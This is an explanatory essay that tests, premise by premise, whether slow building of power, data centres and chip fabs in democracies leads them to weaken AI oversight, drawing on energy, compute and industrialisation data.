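# Does slow construction in democracies lead them to weaken AI oversight?

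## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence depends on heavy construction. Companies train and run their largest AI models in data centres, which are full of specialised chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. The chips are made in factories called fabs, which cost billions of dollars each. China adds electricity supply several times faster than the United States, and some fabs take longer to build in the United States than in East Asia. Some people conclude from these facts that democracies cannot build as fast as their rivals and will therefore relax their AI safety rules to keep up.

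The argument has five premises:

1. Rivals of the democracies, China above all, build power supply, data centres and fabs faster than democracies do.
2. Faster building wins a lead in AI, or keeps one.
3. Democracies cannot close the gap by building faster themselves.
4. Looser oversight of AI would buy enough speed to make up for the slow building.
5. Governments therefore loosen it.

The physical buildout is the construction of the power supply, data centres and chip factories (fabs) that AI needs. It gives a country compute, the computing capacity to train and run AI models. Developers watch one delay especially closely, the time to power, which is the time from the decision to build a data centre until the site has electricity and can run.

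Premises 1 and 2 have many public advocates. In Fortune (2025), the electricity analyst David Fishman attributed China's lead to long-term planning, which puts power plants and lines in place before demand arrives, while American projects run into permitting delays, local opposition and fragmented market rules. The Washington Examiner opinion column *America has the chips. Here's what it's missing in race with China* states premise 2 without qualification, saying that whichever country adds reliable electricity fastest will train the most powerful models. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, write only that the power buildout could help China narrow the gap.

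Many of the people who worry most about electricity disagree with premise 3. Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office in October 2025 about an "electron gap" between the United States and China. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 (Lehane 2025). He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, which makes sense only if America can build much faster than it does. New Kerala's *US AI Ambitions Stalled by Grid Delays, China Gains Edge* reports on a congressional hearing where one speaker said that "winning the AI race requires winning the energy race", and a witness from a free-market think tank concluded that Congress should pass permitting reform, which would change the law to shorten or limit the reviews a project must go through. Others favour industrial policy, meaning subsidies,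 loans and tax breaks for a chosen industry. If measures like these close the construction gap, a government doesn't need to make up for it by other means, and the argument fails at premise 3.

### One data centre, two kinds of rules

The word "regulation" covers two bodies of law here. Construction rules are the permits, environmental reviews, grid procedures and plant safety licences that govern what people build. AI oversight consists of rules and checks on AI models and their developers, such as testing, disclosure, incident reports, audits and powers to block a release. A nuclear reactor's licence is a strict safety rule, but it belongs with the construction rules. A government could halve the time it takes to license a reactor and still keep every test of AI models.

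Suppose OpenAI trains a new model at its flagship campus in Abilene, Texas. Long before training starts, someone has to get an air permit for any gas turbines or large backup generators on the site, because these emit pollutants that the Clean Air Act limits. Someone also has to apply for a grid connection, and the grid operator has to work out whether the lines can carry the load. Neither procedure has anything to do with AI, and the generators would need the same permit if the data center streamed films.

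Months or years later, when the company has a finished model, testers may want to know whether it can help a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. This testing is AI oversight, and the questions would be the same if the company had trained the model in Norway. For example, an American order of June 2026 provides for the federal government to take up to a month to vet the most advanced models for national security risks before their public release, according to Fortune (2026).

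Lehane's letter contains requests on both construction and oversight, under separate headings. On construction, he asks for fast-track air permitting for projects that keep the grid reliable, uniform rules for backup generators, and quicker grid connections for data centres that agree to cut their demand when supply is short. On oversight, he asks Congress to shield companies from state laws on the security and safety of frontier models (the most capable ones) if those companies work voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI systems. He proposes doing this through pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

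A faster air permit lets a data centre start running sooner. A lighter test lets a finished model reach the public sooner, but it adds no electricity. Premise 4 therefore assumes that time saved on testing can offset time lost to slow construction. In a hypothetical case where a power shortage delays a developer by twelve months and a pre-release test takes one month, abolishing the test still leaves the developer eleven months behind. Repeated tests could add up, since a developer may release several models a year, but the developer can also train its next model while testers examine the last one, in which case much of the testing time doesn't delay its research. Premise 4 holds only if oversight slows developers and weakening it would save enough time to be comparable with the delay from slow construction.

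### The race as a reason to regulate less

Officials and companies have long said that regulating AI would mean losing the race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects many examples. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release, set up a website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They wrote there that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer's *How Silicon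 Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes this line and many like it.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the doctrine behind such statements the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents hold that each month gained does more for national security than any risk reduction oversight could achieve in the near term. They conclude that a state should delay oversight until its lead is safe, or, in Abiri's paraphrase, "win first and tidy up later". He identifies three assumptions behind the doctrine.

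The *durable lead* assumption is that a country can turn a short burst of deregulated speed into a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close. The *low drag* assumption is that licensing, disclosure and mandatory tests that try to make a model misbehave slow developers enough to matter in the race, so that removing these rules yields a real gain in speed. The name is confusing, because the assumption is that rules cause a good deal of drag. The *net strategic benefit* assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

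Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the durable lead by citing a public ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research. They think the leader's progress will then compound, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Someone who holds this view can accept all of Abiri's figures and reply that they predate the point at which leads begin to compound. The disagreement is about whether such a point lies ahead, which cannot be settled with a ranking from 2025.

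There is a similar disagreement about net benefit. Adherents of the dominance doctrine assume that whoever builds a superhuman system can keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect equally fast progress but think that humanity will probably lose control of such a system, so that winning the race brings no security. Much of Abiri's counter-evidence on low drag comes from finance, cars and medicines. It shows that rules need not slow an industry down, but not how much rules on AI would slow its development.

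His three assumptions only partly overlap with the five premises. The assumption of a durable lead bears on premise 2. The assumption of low drag is close to premise 4 but weaker, since it requires only that rules slow developers noticeably, whereas premise 4 requires that dropping the rules make up for a deficit in power plants and fabs. None of his assumptions corresponds to premise 1 or 3. He mentions data centres mainly as one of the reasons people give for expecting a lead to last.

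That absence reflects the public debate, which is mostly about the race in general. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) opens with a race against "adversaries" and says that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The grounds it gives are fifty differing sets of state rules, ideological bias in models and state laws that reach across state borders; building times are not among them. The order does mention data centres in a section on the federal law that the president's advisers are to draft. The draft may not override state laws on AI compute and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The order thus treats AI regulation separately from infrastructure law.

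The White House had already treated rules on AI and construction permitting separately in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan has one section on AI innovation and another on building infrastructure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In a passage about rules on AI that Construction Dive quoted, the White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". TechTarget reported its complaint about construction, which was that environmental permitting and other regulations made it "almost impossible" to build at the speed required. The White House proposed to speed up permitting.

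Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, came closer to linking the two. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and he compared the prospect of "50 new regulations" from American states with Beijing's energy subsidies for Chinese companies, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Even this comparison concerns the price of electricity more than the speed of construction. Later that day he issued a milder statement, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". Huang had a commercial interest, because the US government was then barring Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China.

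None of these speakers sets out all five premises. The argument about slow construction is narrower than the general argument about a race, and it needs its own evidence. When a government loosens AI oversight and mentions China, that supports the general argument, but it supports the narrower one only if slow construction contributed to the decision.

### Prediction, recommendation and the strength of the claim

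Predicting that democracies will loosen AI oversight is different from recommending that they do, and a person can do either without the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) draw this distinction in *Against racing to AGI* when they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. They point to a well-known scenario by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who predict a race to AGI between the United States and China without endorsing one. Similarly, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that countries competing to reach AGI first may each cut back their safety work and safety rules to keep pace, so they urge the United States to put safety ahead of racing. Cruz and Vance, by contrast, recommended loosening oversight.

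The two claims also fail under different conditions. The recommendation needs premise 4 to be true. It also needs something beyond the five premises, like Abiri's net strategic benefit, because loosening oversight to gain speed is worthwhile only if it leaves the country safer. The prediction needs much less, since a government may loosen its rules because ministers believe, even wrongly, that this will gain speed. Proof that AI oversight places almost no burden on developers would therefore defeat the case for loosening it, but the prediction might still hold.

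The prediction has three versions, which differ in strength. In the strongest, slow construction *forces* democracies to loosen oversight because they have no other way to keep up. Showing this would require evidence that permitting reform, subsidies and building in allied countries had all fallen short, and that looser oversight made up the difference. We would also expect governments of every party to loosen oversight, including those that had wanted strict rules. A single democracy that kept up without loosening oversight would be strong evidence against this version.

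A weaker claim is that slow construction *pushes* governments to loosen oversight, meaning that it makes loosening more likely but not inevitable. The evidence for a push would be that governments with the worst power shortages loosen oversight sooner or further than those with spare capacity, or that the same government loosens it as its shortage gets worse. Testimony would also help, especially from officials who used to support oversight and say they stopped because of construction delays.

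Finally, the rival's speed may only be an *excuse* for a decision that people wanted anyway. If so, the same people should have sought the same relief before the gap opened, or while saying that their country is ahead, and they should also attack some rules that have little to do with speed. There are signs of this. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the Senate in 2018, years before electricity for AI became a political issue, that restrictions on innovation in fields such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has used the race to argue against rules on copyrighted material. And when Trump put off an earlier version of his order on vetting models in May 2026, the reason he gave was "we're leading China". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that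 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had spoken with him in the hours before.

The timing of those conversations does not prove that they changed his mind, and a company that profits from an argument may still be right. Transformer also has a stake in the wider dispute. It discloses that its main funder financed research groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on competition with China. The same decision can involve both a push and an excuse, as when an official who fears a power shortage listens to a company that has always disliked the rules. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the government would have loosened its rules without the shortage.

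## How fast democracies and their rivals build

Premise 1 is that China and other rivals build power supply, data centres and fabs faster than democracies do. The evidence is strong for power supply but limited for data centres. For fabs, it shows that the United States builds slowly but several other democracies do not.

### Power

China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, according to Lehane, a ratio of more than eight to one. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. Other counts of American additions give a lower ratio, though still above six to one. Wind and solar made up 83 per cent of the Chinese additions, according to REGlobal.

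The gap widened in 2025. China installed 315 gigawatts of solar and 119 of wind, both records, and its total generating capacity rose by 16.1 per cent to 3,890 gigawatts, according to official statistics reported in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That implies a net gain of about 540 gigawatts. American developers added 53 gigawatts, the most in a year since 2002, and planned a record 86 for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

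China has added power capacity more slowly since. Its installed capacity grew from 3,750 gigawatts at the end of October 2025 (Porylo, *China Installed Power Capacity Up 17.3% Y/Y*) to 4,160 gigawatts a year later, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

| Capacity added (gigawatts) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 | 51 |
| 2025 | about 540 | 53 |
| 2026 | about 410 (twelve months to October) | 86 (planned for the calendar year) |

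The two columns are not fully comparable because the Chinese figures subtract closures and the EIA's figures for 2025 and 2026 don't. Fifteen of the 53 gigawatts added in the United States in 2025 were also batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Developers finish some projects late, but if they complete the 86 gigawatts planned for 2026, the ratio of Chinese to American additions will fall from about ten to one in 2025 to about five to one. Yew and Wen report that China's target for 2026 to 2030 is 1,500 gigawatts, or 300 a year, which is slower than its 2025 pace.

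Capacity is the most that a plant can produce at any one moment, and a solar farm reaches it only around noon on clear days. To find the energy delivered in a year, one multiplies capacity by the equivalent number of hours at full output. Suppose that this number is 1,200 for Chinese solar, a typical value, out of the 8,760 hours in a year. The panels that China installed in 2025 then deliver

315 GW × 1,200 hours = 378,000 gigawatt-hours a year,

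and dividing by 8,760 hours gives an average of about 43 gigawatts. Nuclear reactors running 90 per cent of the time would need only 48 gigawatts of capacity to match that. Large American solar farms tend to stand in sunnier places, and many of them turn to follow the sun, so 2,000 hours is a fair assumption for them. The 27 gigawatts that the United States added in 2025 then yield about 54,000 gigawatt-hours. China thus added nearly twelve times as much solar capacity as the United States but only about seven times as much solar energy. A data centre also runs through the night, so solar power can supply it only with help from batteries or other plants.

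The same discount applies to national totals. Wind and solar accounted for 47.3 per cent of China's capacity in 2025 but 22 per cent of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025. Generation by larger producers grew by 1.8 per cent over those months, according to a Yicai headline, while capacity grew by 10.9 per cent. The generation figure excludes small rooftop systems, so true growth was somewhat higher.

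China is still far ahead in electricity generation. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Yew and Wen. In 2000 it had generated only a third as much as the United States, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They calculate that China's annual generation grew by more than twenty times as much as America's between 2005 and 2024. China is also adding power that doesn't depend on the weather. It started building 94.5 gigawatts of coal plants in 2024, the most in ten years, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s construction of new coal-power plants ‘reached 10-year high’ in 2024*.

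These figures measure how much each country builds, not how quickly it can finish a project. American electricity demand barely grew for about fifteen years after 2007, so utilities had little reason to add plants, which explains part of the twentyfold gap. Demand has since returned, and supply is struggling to keep up. PJM operates the grid in a region stretching from Chicago to the Atlantic coast, including Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. It buys promises of future capacity at auction, and its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply, according to EconoTimes (2026).

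### Data centres

A developer cares less about a country's total electricity supply than about how soon a single site can get power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to estimate the value of this "time to power" for a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre filled with Nvidia GB200 chips in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

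For each country, they estimated what construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes would cost, and when the site could open. They set these costs against twelve years of income from renting out the chips, plus the site's estimated value afterwards. They discounted future money at about 6 per cent a year, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. They ran the calculation once for a site that waits for a grid connection and once for a site that burns gas in its own turbines until the connection arrives, then averaged the two results.

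The UAE came first, the United States second and Germany last. The ranking closely follows the estimated time from project approval to first operation, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth place, and if they took nine months less, it would overtake the UAE.

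A one-year delay costs the American site $543 million, or about 5.5 per cent of its total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks $338 million. According to the Carnegie analysis, a company should therefore be willing to pay at least double the usual American power price to open a year sooner. The consultancy CRA (2025) estimated a much smaller premium of almost 25 per cent, probably because it assumed a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt. The Carnegie site is worth about $100 million per megawatt over its life, so a year of its output is far more valuable.

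Simple discounting explains most of the $543 million. If all of a site's profits arrive one year late, discounting at 6 per cent cuts their value by 5.7 per cent (1 − 1/1.06). The figure therefore captures little beyond an investor's loss from waiting. The paper also argues that a company which opens sooner can train better models, win more customers and use those models to build the next ones. The calculation uses rental prices for chips, so it leaves out that advantage. A developer in a close race could lose much more from a year's delay than this estimate.

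The ranking gives little support to Premise 1. China is not among the ten countries, so the model cannot show whether China builds data centres faster than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the Chinese system can override local opposition and speed up permits, but they give no timeline for China. The UAE, an American partner, is the only rival to democracy on their list that builds faster than the United States, and it leads by two months. The fastest democracy builds eighteen months faster than the slowest.

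Even the two months are uncertain. The authors have moderate to high confidence in their American timeline and less in the others. For the United States, they used twenty large projects from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Sites with their own power had taken an average of 13 months to start running, and sites on the grid had taken 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 because queues are growing and the database may favour unusually fast projects. They had less evidence for the UAE, where nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more when GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared costs in the two countries. GovAI found similar total costs but left out differences in how long a grid connection takes.

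The timelines also understate how long building takes where permitting is slow, because they start once a project has its main permits and are based on a favourable location within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts. If a developer spends two years looking for a town that will accept the project, the American figure doesn't include those years.

Still, the best American projects are very fast. The first phase of OpenAI's campus in Abilene was running within about a year and a half of the start of construction. Amazon brought nearly 500 megawatts online for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, within eighteen months. The European Union announced a programme of "AI Gigafactories" in early 2025, but more than a year later nobody had started building one.

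### Chip factories

John VerWey's CSET study *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for several hundred fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States.

Over those three decades, three East Asian democracies built fabs faster than China, and the United States was only about five weeks slower. American construction slowed over time, and in the 2010s the average American fab took 918 days, against 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan. These averages mix small plants with very large ones, and few companies built new fabs in the United States in that decade, so a handful of slow projects could have raised the American average.

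TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took longer to start production at its first plant in Arizona than at its plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. It began building the Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. It began work in Kumamoto in April 2022 and started production in December 2024, two years and eight months later. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock and finished the main building in about twenty months.

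The Arizona fab makes more advanced chips than the one in Kumamoto, which explains some of the difference. But TSMC also postponed production in Arizona by a year in 2023, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2025 that every step there had needed a permit and that the work had taken at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Japan has had delays too. TSMC put off work on a second Kumamoto fab in 2025, and Wei blamed the local traffic caused by the first.

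### Is democracy the cause?

There is serious evidence that autocracies industrialise faster. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) studied most countries over two centuries in *Regimes and Industrialization*, a working paper for the V-Dem Institute, which collects data on democracy. They expected autocracies to have an advantage for three reasons. Autocrats depend on a narrow elite, which they can reward with subsidies and tariffs for particular industries. They have more to fear from wars and revolts, so they want railways and steel for their armies. They can also use force against people who stand in the way, for example by seizing land for a factory instead of negotiating with thousands of owners.

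The authors used four measures of industrialisation: railway freight, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and manufacturing's share of the economy. The longest series run from 1816 to 2012 and cover more than 170 countries. To measure democracy, they took V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, and turned it into a running total, because a steelworks or a railway reflects decisions made decades earlier. If P is a country's score in a given year, its "democracy stock" S is

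S(this year) = P(this year) + 0.99 × S(last year),

so that past years count slightly less as they recede. They then estimated how this stock relates to industrialisation five years later, taking account of income and population. Their method compares each country with itself over time, so fixed differences such as coal deposits can't produce the result, and it also removes changes that affected the whole world in a given year.

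Two hypothetical autocracies, otherwise alike, illustrate the size of the effect. One becomes a democracy with a democracy score of 0.8, about that of Britain in the 1950s, and stays one for ten years, while the other remains an autocracy. After fifteen years, the autocracy should carry 49 per cent more railway freight and make 24 per cent more iron and steel, and manufacturing should make up about three percentage points more of its economy. The relationship is stronger for energy consumption.

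Some of these results are shaky. The estimate for iron and steel is not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis, though it is in several alternative ones. The effect on railway freight largely disappears after controlling for how much freight a country carried in the preceding years. The general pattern holds after leaving out formerly communist countries, and in all but one case it also holds after leaving out any single region. The paper calls industrialisation "one of the few areas where autocracies may enjoy a significant advantage over democracies".

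The study acknowledges that its evidence supports only a tendency. Many African autocracies never industrialised, and England industrialised without an autocrat. It also cautions that faster industrialisation does not necessarily mean faster economic growth. The study is further limited as evidence for premise 1 because it measures the output of heavy industry, not how long anything takes to build. A democracy that moves from steel into software will use less energy and carry less freight, even if it can build a power plant as quickly as ever.

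Japan and Taiwan show that a democracy can quickly build some of the most complex factories in the world. Taiwan is the less clear example because the state that backed TSMC at its founding in 1987, the year martial law ended, was an autocracy. Autocratic planning arguably deserves some credit for what followed. But Taiwan has elected its president directly since 1996, and its fabs of the 2010s took less time to build than China's.

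France built power plants on a scale few countries have matched. After the 1973 oil shock, Pierre Messmer's government decided to produce nearly all of the country's electricity from nuclear power. The state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of nearly identical design, and most took between five and seven years to build. EDF connected about forty to the grid in the 1980s alone. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth in 1973 to about three quarters in 1990.

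France held free elections throughout, but Messmer announced the plan in March 1974 after little democratic debate and without a vote in parliament. Protesters fought several of the plants, and a man died when police used grenades against a demonstration at Creys-Malville in 1977. Opponents won at Plogoff in Brittany, where François Mitterrand cancelled the planned reactors after his election as president in 1981. The French case fits the part of the V-Dem argument that says a government able to ignore local objections builds faster. It also shows that a democracy can have such a government, and that voters can stop a single project without ending the programme.

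France later became very slow at building. EDF started building a reactor at Flamanville in Normandy in December 2007 and planned to finish it in about five years. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, seventeen years later. France was a democracy in both periods, so democracy alone can't explain the change. When EDF started work at Flamanville, it hadn't begun a reactor for many years, and the design was new and more complicated.

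South Korea's building speed also varies by industry. On VerWey's figures, it builds fabs faster than China. Yet it is one of the two slowest countries in the Carnegie model, mainly because of its grid. A transmission line from its east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A company can build a fab on its own land, but a power line has to cross the land of many people who gain nothing from it. Construction speed seems to depend at least as much on the kind of project as on the kind of government.

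### What holds up American projects

American builders lose time to permits, grid queues, local opposition, and shortages of equipment and workers. None of these delays comes from AI oversight, and some have more to do with democracy than others.

Permit delays vary widely between places. OpenAI's Abilene project got its initial permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. In New Carlisle, officials handled the construction and air-quality permits at the same time. Long power lines and fabs tend to need more approvals, from more authorities. Solar farms can also have trouble getting permits because they take up so much land. One developer of solar power for data centres told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting was the main obstacle to its business.

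**Grid queues.** Connecting a new power source in the United States took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Grid operators study proposed projects and determine what upgrades the lines need. This process dates from a time when developers proposed a few large plants, but wind and solar developers now submit many smaller projects. Speculative applications also lengthen the queue. People in the industry told Carnegie that two thirds of data centres' requests for power are withdrawn when developers have to pay to keep their place.

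Data centres wait one to three years for a grid connection in most of the United States, but up to seven in Northern Virginia. Texas connects new power plants to its grid in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the country. Its grid operator lets a plant connect before all the line upgrades are ready, and orders it to cut its output when the lines are too full. Texas is as democratic as Virginia, so this difference comes from procedure.

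Many developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. They expect to do so at about 30 per cent of planned American data centres, usually with gas. This can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner, though the electricity costs more and it is hard to supply the very largest campuses with on-site turbines. Without this option, Phillips-Robins and colleagues write, American timelines "would look more like Germany's".

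Local residents object to data centres because of noise, water use, pollution and, above all, the fear of higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and a further $98 billion in the following three months. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents packed its meetings. In July 2026 New York paused some data centre permits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centre construction, but it has little chance of passing.

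Local opposition is the cause of delay that depends most directly on democracy, since it works through council votes, lawsuits and elections. Its effect on total national construction is harder to judge, because a developer turned away in one county often builds in another, and the dollar figures include projects that were only delayed. But the opposition is growing, and developers can't avoid a statewide pause as easily as a vote in one town.

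**Shortages of equipment and workers.** Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, up from about one year before the pandemic. Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) lists the turbine shortage among the main obstacles to the gas plants that American utilities now want. Even so, during 2025 developers cancelled only 1.5 of the 51.6 gigawatts of fossil-fuel capacity they were planning at the start of the year.

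These shortages also affect autocracies that import their equipment. China suffers less from the transformer shortage because it has a large industry making them, which also sells some to the United States. Transformer makers could expand, but each large unit is custom-made by skilled workers, who are scarce. The makers are also wary of expanding because they have seen earlier booms end in slumps and are uncertain about tariffs.

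## Whether building faster means leading in AI

China has added far more power capacity than the United States for many years, yet the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. This counts against premise 2, the claim that faster building wins or keeps a lead in AI. Compute requires advanced chips as well as power plants, and China is short of such chips.

### The scarcest input

A company that trains or runs AI models needs chips, buildings with cooling and network equipment to house them, and electricity. A surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, so

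chips running = the smallest of (chips bought, chips the buildings can hold, chips the power supply can feed).

A company can run only as many chips as it both owns and can power, so it gains nothing by adding chips or power when it is short of the other. For example, another power station doesn't help a company that has 600,000 chips and enough power for a million.

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Take a million of Nvidia's B300 chips, which brought in most of the company's AI revenue at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Each has a rated power of up to 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, because the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling use electricity too. The million chips therefore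 need

1,000,000 × 1.4 kW × 2 = 2.8 gigawatts,

or the output of about three large nuclear reactors. If they run at that level all year and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is

2,800,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 = about $2.5 billion.

The chips cost about $40 billion at roughly $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses. Spread over five years of use, that is $8 billion a year, more than three times the electricity bill. By an older rule of thumb in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, $10 billion per gigawatt, the buildings would add another $28 billion.

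Chinese subsidies that halved the price of electricity, the kind Jensen Huang complained about, would thus save the owner of these chips only about $1.2 billion a year. Getting a grid connection a year late would be much worse, because $40 billion worth of chips may stand idle while newer models make them obsolete.

### Who has the compute

Almost three-quarters of the world's compute in advanced AI clusters was in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the American share has since stayed at about that level. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of AI compute in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

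China's share is the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public. Smugglers also bring in chips that don't appear in official sales figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That would be roughly a third of China's total compute, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also rent computing capacity in other countries, which American export rules generally permit.

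None of this is likely to reverse the ranking. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the needs of Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, though ChinaTalk is confident only that this is right to within a factor of ten. *Why America Wins*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's race scenario, put China's share of advanced chips at 15 per cent in 2024, only a fifth of the American share.

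The United States built this lead despite being slow to build fabs, because it buys most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. Unlike power, which has to be supplied where the data centre stands, chips can be imported, so slow fab construction matters mainly as a security risk. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Such shocks would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

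### Why chips limit China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the US and its allies also restrict sales of the machines needed to make them. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

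Huawei most lacks high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Other Chinese designers would add little, since they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

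China has far more electricity than these chips can use. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and supplies its computing equipment with 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At the same rate, all the chips that Huawei will make in 2026 would need

880,000 × 2.1 kW = about 1.8 gigawatts,

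before cooling. The solar panels that China installed in 2025 supply more than twenty times as much on average, so building power stations even faster would not give China any more AI compute at present.

Plentiful power does help China in one way, by letting it run inefficient chips. A data centre full of H100s needs about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, a third less than Horinger uses per chip before cooling is counted. But a company still has to obtain the chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans a site of roughly one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's efficiency, filling the site with chips would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 output.

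### Does power limit the United States?

In the United States, power is harder to get than chips. By the same arithmetic as for the million B300s, the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is due to produce in 2026 would need at least 16 gigawatts, and most AI chips go to American sites. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Kennedy (2026), in *Power Is the First AI Policy*, reports that developers had delayed or cancelled nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned for 2026, and blames a shortage of power equipment. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* says the difficulty lies in connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid, not in a shortage of energy itself.

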